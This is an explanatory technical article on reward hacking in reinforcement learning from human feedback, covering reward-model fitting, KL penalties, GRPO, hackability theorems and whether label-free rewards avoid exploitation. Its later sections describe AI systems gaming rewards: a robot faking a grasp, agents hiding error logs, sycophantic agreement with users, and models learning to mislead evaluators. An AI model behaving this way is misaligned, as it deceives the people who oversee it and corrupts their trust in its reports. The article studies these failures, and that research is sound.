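# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether label-free rewards avoid it

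## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour and receives a numerical score for it (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is easy to define for chess or a video game, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful and truthful answer, so RLHF estimates the score. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained using that network's predictions as the reward.

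The learned reward is never an exact estimate of human preferences, and training can raise the score while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. Since about 2025, several research groups have proposed rewards that use no human labels, partly to save money and partly in the hope that such rewards are harder to exploit.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the current form of the method using simulated robots and Atari games. Agents in these environments need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. The researchers therefore had people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and pick the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair. They asked for comparisons because people gave much more consistent answers that way than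 when they had to assign absolute scores. A neural network learned a reward from those choices, and the agent trained on the network's output. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Both teams started with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and fine-tuned it on examples written by people. The result is a first policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to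 a prompt.

The developers then sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The person preferred the second answer. Developers train the reward model on many thousands of such choices. The model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that produces a score.

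A choice is not a number, so fitting the network takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) for each pair. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

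This formula uses only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change its predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this shift also leaves the best policy unchanged.

The Bradley-Terry formula also treats disagreement between people as chance. If people split three to one over a pair, it gives the same reward difference whether each of them is unsure or a quarter of them firmly prefer the other option. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries and took unusual care over instructions and feedback to their labellers, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Christiano and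 colleagues added to the formula a constant 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

### Training the policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step is to train the policy for the highest average reward. This goes wrong wherever the reward model is wrong, and the reward model is least reliable on responses unlike the ones people compared. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

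maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The developers choose the positive number β. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses the policy now produces. It is zero if nothing has changed, and a response that has become ten times as probable enters the average as log 10, about 2.3. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the outputs the reward model was trained on.

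The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy takes the old probability of each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward over β, and rescales. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives B 23%. With β = 0.25 it gives B 86%, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. A response that had no probability at the start gets none at the end, however high its reward.

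Computing Z(x) for a real model would require summing over every possible response, so developers approach the solution in small steps by reinforcement learning. The formula is still useful for calculating the effect of a reward error. If the reward model overrates one answer by e, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one increase by a factor of exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148.

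Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to calculate a reward from the policy's own probabilities. The resulting method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it needs the same human labels.

### GRPO: scoring a response against its group

For the small steps, both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm with the name PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good response from an ordinary one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with that network. Its method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes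 for each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO keeps each step small with a clipping rule taken from PPO.

Suppose four responses have rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1. The squared distances from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by the size of the group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does). Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, and doesn't push the middle two either way. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four responses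 had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens on prompts that are too easy or too hard, and when the policy's answers have become similar.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantage of a rare high score. In groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a response that scores 1 gets an advantage of 7.9 if all the others score 0, but an advantage of 1 if half the group scores 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. It reports a proposal to drop the division, though this would give less weight to hard questions that a few responses get right. A rare response that scores high because of a flaw in the reward gets the same large advantage as a rare correct one.

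The original GRPO keeps the KL penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient to 0.04. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent projects omit the penalty when a fixed rule supplies the reward, such as checking for a match with a known answer. They warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the response.

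### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward of a response is the score it would get from someone who judged it exactly by what people want. This score usually can't be observed, so training uses a proxy reward instead, which may come from a reward model, rules or an LLM judge. Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

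The two earlier answers show the difference. Suppose A's score of 0 is correct, but B's score of 1 is a mistake and its true reward is −1. Before training, B is chosen 10% of the time, so the average proxy reward is 0.1 and the average true reward is −0.1. After training with β = 0.25, B is chosen 86% of the time. This is reward hacking, because the average proxy reward has risen to 0.86 while the average true reward has fallen to −0.86. If B's true reward were 0.5, the reward model would still be wrong, but the same training would raise the average true reward from 0.05 to 0.43.

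The learned reward also depends on whose preferences are collected. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and compare responses, and claimed only that InstructGPT followed the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves.

The best-known early case of a policy exploiting human feedback comes from the 2017 work on simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that went with it, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that to the people judging the clips it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier to judge. (By the strict definition one would also want to know that the robot had grasped better before. The post gives no figures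 on that, and the term commonly covers such cases anyway.)

The reward model may have predicted correctly here which clip people would choose, but people chose the wrong clip because of where the camera stood. More labels from the same camera would have made the proxy a more exact copy of a wrong judgement. Christiano and colleagues found a different failure in the game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of the run. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

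In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "avoiding reward hacking" as one of five practical research problems. Reward hacking, as they described it, occurs when an easy solution formally satisfies the objective but defeats the designer's intent. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. They identified several general causes, including Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it under strong optimisation. For example, a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it works harder, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain.

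### The case for doing without human labels

Training InstructGPT's reward model required human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a new task or a changed policy can require new ones. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, object that human annotation is expensive and possibly biased. They also anticipate models whose work people can no longer judge directly. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, object to the cost too, and write that preference data are prone to reward hacking. Checking answers against known solutions avoids the reward model, but somebody has to supply the solutions, or test suites for code, and for many tasks there are none.

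Both pairs of complaints lead to a label-free reward, which training can compute without human preference labels or reference answers. Zhao and colleagues reward the policy for its own confidence. Gorbett and Shirazi call this kind of reward self-referential because it comes entirely from the policy's own outputs or probabilities. They prefer to score a response by its probability under a second model, and argue that a policy cannot game this score merely by agreeing with itself.

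The argument from cost is sound, but the argument from hacking is weaker. Gorbett and Shirazi support it with a 2022 mathematical analysis by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which applies to imperfect rewards whether or not they come from people. The training procedure also treats both kinds of reward the same way. Zhao and colleagues keep GRPO and the objective given above, including the KL penalty, and only replace the reward with a confidence score. An answer that the confidence score overrates gains the same factor of exp(e/β) as an answer that a reward model overrates.

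Whether the gains last is also unsettled. In October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) was still investigating whether rewarding a model's average confidence leads to sustained improvement in reasoning. Replacing human judgments with another source of reward removes some errors, such as that of the evaluator who cannot see behind the robot's hand, but it is an open question which errors remain and which new ones the replacement introduces.

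## Why almost any imperfect reward can be exploited

Gorbett and Shirazi's case against human preference data cites a theorem from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The theorem states that, with a few exceptions, a proxy reward is safe to optimise only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Otherwise, some change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The theorem does not establish whether training will make such a change.

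### Two policies in the wrong order

Write J(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J̃(π) for its average proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if there are policies A and B for which

J̃(A) > J̃(B) but J(A) < J(B).

Suppose a proxy reward scores policy A above policy B, but the true reward scores B above A. Moving from B to A is then reward hacking. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable. They are still unhackable if the proxy gives two policies the same score when one is really better, as long as it never puts them in the wrong order. The definition covers every pair of policies, including pairs that training may never produce. Skalse and colleagues chose it because reinforcement learning is hard to predict. Training often settles on a mediocre policy, and a better optimiser may then suddenly find quite different behaviour.

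Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, or [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and no switch between them raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Raising the proxy reward requires cleaning at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, and skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1. At worst, the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and the true reward stays at 1.

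If the designer rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0], the proxy is hackable. It gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy can also fail by getting the proportions wrong. With true rewards of [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

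The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only if the robot is completely predictable. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing has an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 0.9. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy that was safe for eight policies is hackable once the robot may act at random. This matters for language models, which always act at random in this sense.

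### Why two linear scores conflict

A robot usually acts many times, and each action leads to a new situation, or state. Its total reward adds up the rewards along the way, usually with later ones discounted. To find the average total, it's enough to know how often the policy takes each action in each state. If F(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way, then

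J(π) = the sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

The average reward is therefore linear in the visit counts, so doubling the visits to a place doubles the reward it contributes. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the response is the action, and the average reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward.

We can treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward as a list of weights, one for each coordinate. A small step from one policy to another changes each reward by the weighted sum of the changes in visit counts. Unless the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights point in the same direction, some step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. For the cleaning robot, one such step is to clean the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20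 points less often. This raises the proxy reward [1, 1, 0] by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. A step a hundredth of that size has the same effect on a smaller scale, so the two rewards conflict in any region, however small, where the policy can move a little in every direction (an open set). This argument doesn't apply to the eight predictable policies, because they are isolated points and the robot can only jump between them.

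Skalse and colleagues also give a short proof for policies that can choose randomly between two plans at the start. It carries over to a language model that gives one response per prompt, because a mixture of two distributions over responses is also a distribution over responses. Suppose the true and proxy rewards never conflict, meaning they never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy π has the same true reward as the mixture at some λ = α and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the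 other, which is a conflict. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

A proxy reward can be hackable even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives the worst and best responses equally often averages 1.5 on both, so it has a lower proxy reward but a higher true reward. To be unhackable, the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for every prompt, plus a constant that can differ between prompts.

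### The exceptions

The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Under these conditions, a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases: one of the rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same average score, or both rewards put the policies in the same order. A constant proxy is useless for training, and a proxy with the same ordering is as good as the true reward.

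Skalse and colleagues showed that excluding bad policies, or very random ones, does not rule out conflicts. The theorem still holds for the policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, and for the policies that take one favoured action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1. It holds because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

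For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, however, there is a proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently, but never reverses the true reward's order for any pair. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that would reverse some pair of policies, and stops when the pair is tied, just before the reversal. This is little help to a designer, who would need to know the true reward to construct the proxy this way.

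*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the 2022 statement of this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With one prompt and two possible responses, for instance, a single number describes each policy, so two rewards that aren't constant rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order. The paper also gives another proof of the main theorem, which compares the directions in which a small change to the policy raises each reward fastest. This proof doesn't need linearity, so it also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

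A neural network doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it has far too few weights to set the probability of every possible text independently. The policies it can represent may therefore not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues found that some infinite sets without an open subset allow unhackable pairs and others don't. A particular flawed reward would still be very unlikely to have no conflicts among all the policies that a large network can represent.

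### From a possible fall to an actual one

The theorem would count a reward as hackable whether it misjudges one response in a million or half of them. It also covers changes that training has no reason to make. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], the policies with the highest proxy reward always clean the attic and bedroom, so their true reward is at least 2. A robot that starts by cleaning only the kitchen may get worse before it reaches one of these policies, but it ends up better than it began.

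Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and "arguably too strict", and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. This is partly because the definition is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if training on the proxy would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should check the resulting policy before deploying it instead of trusting the reward.

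In experiments, agents do not always hack a reward that can be hacked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for simulated tasks and trained agents on them. Skalse and colleagues counted five in which optimising the proxy led to reward hacking.

Hackability doesn't measure how much true reward is lost either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that knowing two rewards are hackable isn't enough to tell whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. One remedy is to ignore small conflicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for models of the environment, counting a conflict only if the two scores rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap on each score exceeds a tolerance ε. The same idea gives a simple guarantee for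 rewards. If the proxy is never wrong by more than c on any response, then no pair of policies can be in the wrong order by more than c on both scores. A smaller c gives a stronger guarantee, but a learned reward rarely comes with such a limit on its error.

When an agent acts over many steps, even a small error in the reward can lead to a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a terminal goal, which the designer wants, and an instrumental goal, which is only useful on the way. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward gives even a small amount for the instrumental goal, the agent gets a higher average by staying at that goal forever. This bad policy maximises the proxy reward, so better optimisation makes it more likely.

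### Rewards that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a flawed proxy is bound to do damage. In their model, a person's utility (the true reward here) rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy is fixed, rises with every attribute it includes, and leaves out at least one. A machine keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches, or approaches, the highest value the resources allow.

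If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The reason is simple: as long as anything remains of an omitted attribute, the machine can trade it for a little more of an included one. This may or may not be a disaster, depending on how bad the minimum is. For the stronger result, that utility ends below any level one cares to name, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions:

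- For every level of utility, the set of achievable states with at least that utility is compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough for the compactness condition to hold. The condition fails if gaining one unit of one attribute always means losing one unit of another and people value the two equally, since the trade then never makes anyone worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the condition is necessary. When it fails, they can construct an incomplete proxy that a machine can optimize to its limit while utility keeps returning above some fixed level.

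Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that these two start at 3 each, that diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and that no value can fall below zero. Utility starts at 18. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through the point where all four values are 5 and utility is 20, the maximum. But the proxy is only 10 there and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1. Here the floor at zero limits the loss, which is why the theorem needs a lower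 floor for its stronger conclusion.

This result is more specific than Skalse and colleagues' theorem in describing where optimisation ends up, but it applies to fewer cases. For example, it does not cover RLHF with a KL penalty, which does not push the proxy to its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show what happens under different assumptions. If the machine has to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Utility can also keep rising if people replace the proxy often enough and always include the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided that the machine doesn't change the world too fast or waste resources. If the machine may waste resources without limit, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

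### Proxies that are right on average

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject unhackability as a standard because almost no realistic proxy can meet it. They also reject a fixed limit on a proxy's error, since realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But a system that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure doesn't show up in ordinary traffic.

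Their definition therefore starts from a reference policy. A proxy is r-correlated if, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is r, where r > 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

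From this they derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. For a language model, it is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses the new policy produces, minus 1. A response that has become a hundred times as probable counts as 99 in χ² but only 4.6 in KL divergence. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much harsher than a KL penalty on responses the reference policy would hardly ever give.

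The proof puts both rewards in standard units and splits the proxy reward into r times the true reward plus an error, which has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

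Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. A new policy that samples only from the top half of the reference policy's responses has a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80. The error can account for at most 0.60 of this gain, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the policy samples only from the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75, but the error could account for up to 1.80, so a correlation of 0.8 no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. The shortfall grows with stricter selection, and for the top hundredth the proxy gain is 2.67 while the error could account for up to 5.97. The true reward need not fall in any of these cases. If the errors also follow a bell curve and are independent of the true reward, it rises by 0.64, 1.40 and 2.13 standard deviations respectively.

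The bound has three practical limits. First, it applies only if the reference policy gives some probability to everything the new policy might do. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's can become very large, and χ² with it. Second, nobody can calculate r without knowing the true reward. Third, the bound may be too weak to guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy is better than the reference policy on both rewards, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

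They tested the chi-squared penalty in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues: the traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation whose proxy omits the political downsides of restrictions, and a diabetes simulation whose proxy gives the most weight to the cost of insulin. The fourth was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes and gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

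| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

All five policies scored below their reference policy without a penalty and above it with one, though in the pandemic simulation the gain was small compared with the gain from training on the true reward. In RLHF, the policy trained with the usual KL penalty scored 16.81, close to the chi-squared result and within the spread between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too, so the "true reward" in that row is itself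 a proxy. They also used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not do.

In the diabetes simulation, training with the more usual penalty on changes in the policy's actions did not improve on the reference policy. Slightly reducing each insulin dose changes the actions only a little, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the trained and reference policies visit each state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ over long conversations or when a model uses tools.

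Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition and train against the worst case. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, calculate which of them would be worst for the current policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on that one. If g is the proxy gain, and the true reward is again in standard units, their guarantee is

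true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain for the top half of responses from 0.25 to 0.28. But it doesn't make more policies safe, because both bounds are positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²) × χ²).

In the experiments, the robust policies had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected given that they were trained for this, and were competitive on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use an auxiliary network to estimate χ² in environments with many steps. Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too little training, so the policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached, where neither guarantee applies. Training the network more reduced these visits considerably. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases when they calculate worst-case rewards and report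 their frequency separately. They also acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

The threshold for hacking is also open to criticism. Marklund and colleagues point out that the choice of reference policy is free, so a policy can fall below a very good reference and still be useful. A single threshold also doesn't distinguish a policy just below it from one far below it.

### The theorem and the source of the reward

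Skalse and colleagues' proof uses only one fact about the proxy, that it assigns a fixed number to each action in each state. It makes no difference whether the number comes from a network trained on human comparisons, a second model's probability for the response, an LLM judge or a program. Unless Gorbett and Shirazi's own reward ranks all policies exactly as people's true preferences would, it is hackable too, and the theorem they cite counts as much against their method as against RLHF. (Rewards that depend on the policy's current answers or confidence change during training, so a theorem about two fixed rewards doesn't cover them directly.)

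The exceptions don't favour either source of reward. If all that matters about an answer is whether the final number is correct, then a check against the correct number is the true reward and can't be hacked, but the same is true of a human marker who never makes a mistake. Since nearly every proxy can be exploited, the fact that a reward can be exploited doesn't show that its source is worse than another.

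Correlation under the reference policy is more useful for a comparison, because it comes in degrees. With an r of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the guarantee narrowly fails even for a policy that samples from the top half of responses. If a label-free reward and a reward model trained on human comparisons had different correlations on some task, that would be a reason to prefer the one with the higher correlation there. Estimating either correlation requires gold labels (trusted scores) for a sample of the reference policy's responses, so a developer who wants to justify a label-free reward in this way still needs some labels.

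## Where a learned reward goes wrong

A policy can exploit almost any flawed reward, but the remedy depends on how the flaw got there. In RLHF, errors can enter at six places:

1. People choose something other than what they want.
2. Evaluators cannot see or check everything that matters.
3. The formula that turns choices into scores is wrong, or it merges people who disagree.
4. The reward model learns something that merely goes along with quality, such as length or tone.
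5. The policy moves to responses unlike those people compared.
6. The policy interferes with the process that produces the reward.

Answers may grow longer during training for several reasons: people in a hurry vote for long answers, evaluators who can't check the content take length as a sign of care, or the reward model has learned to score answers by length. Giving evaluators more time would help with hurried votes, but it would do little to correct the reward model.

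### People choose something other than what they want

The French government runs a website where visitors ask two language models a question and vote for the better answer. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the project, warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and that a faster answer may seem more reliable whatever its content. A reward model trained on these votes is given only the text, not the speed. But if the faster model also has a recognisable style, the reward model will learn to give that style higher scores, even though some of the votes were due to speed.

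Flattery is a more familiar case. According to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, raters may prefer answers that affirm their own views. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it, although on reflection they would want the correction. A reward model that predicts these choices perfectly scores the agreeing answer 0.41 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58, so a policy that started out agreeing 10% of the time ends up agreeing 86% of the time. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix this, because the reward model already predicts them correctly.

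*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a flawed reward as a mixture,

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s,

where q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is a feature that people reward although it doesn't matter in use, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. Raising q by 1 then multiplies an answer's odds by about 8,100, and raising s by 1 multiplies them by 2.7. Such a reward works well as long as the policy can find better answers. If it can't, because the task is too hard or the answers are all about equally good, s is the only thing left to improve.

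### Evaluators cannot see or check everything

The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object got good ratings because evaluators couldn't judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in such cases. In its model, the evaluator sees only a trace of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The evaluator then chooses between traces according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the reward expected under that belief. If the same events always leave the same trace, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns a reward that measures how good events look to the evaluator, and the best policy under that reward is the one that looks best to the evaluator.

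In one example, an agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log, but the agent can discard error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −2, and not attempting the installation 0. A log with no error message could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of p, they value that log at −2p on average. This is better than a visible failure whenever p is below one half, and RLHF then trains the agent to hide its errors.

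Lang and colleagues describe two faults in trained policies. In deceptive inflation, the policy scores higher on apparent reward than the truly best policy and makes evaluators overestimate its reward more. In overjustification, the policy gives up true reward so that evaluators won't underestimate it. For example, if the evaluator is suspicious when the agent prints nothing, the agent may print a long log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults.

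Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against one of two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

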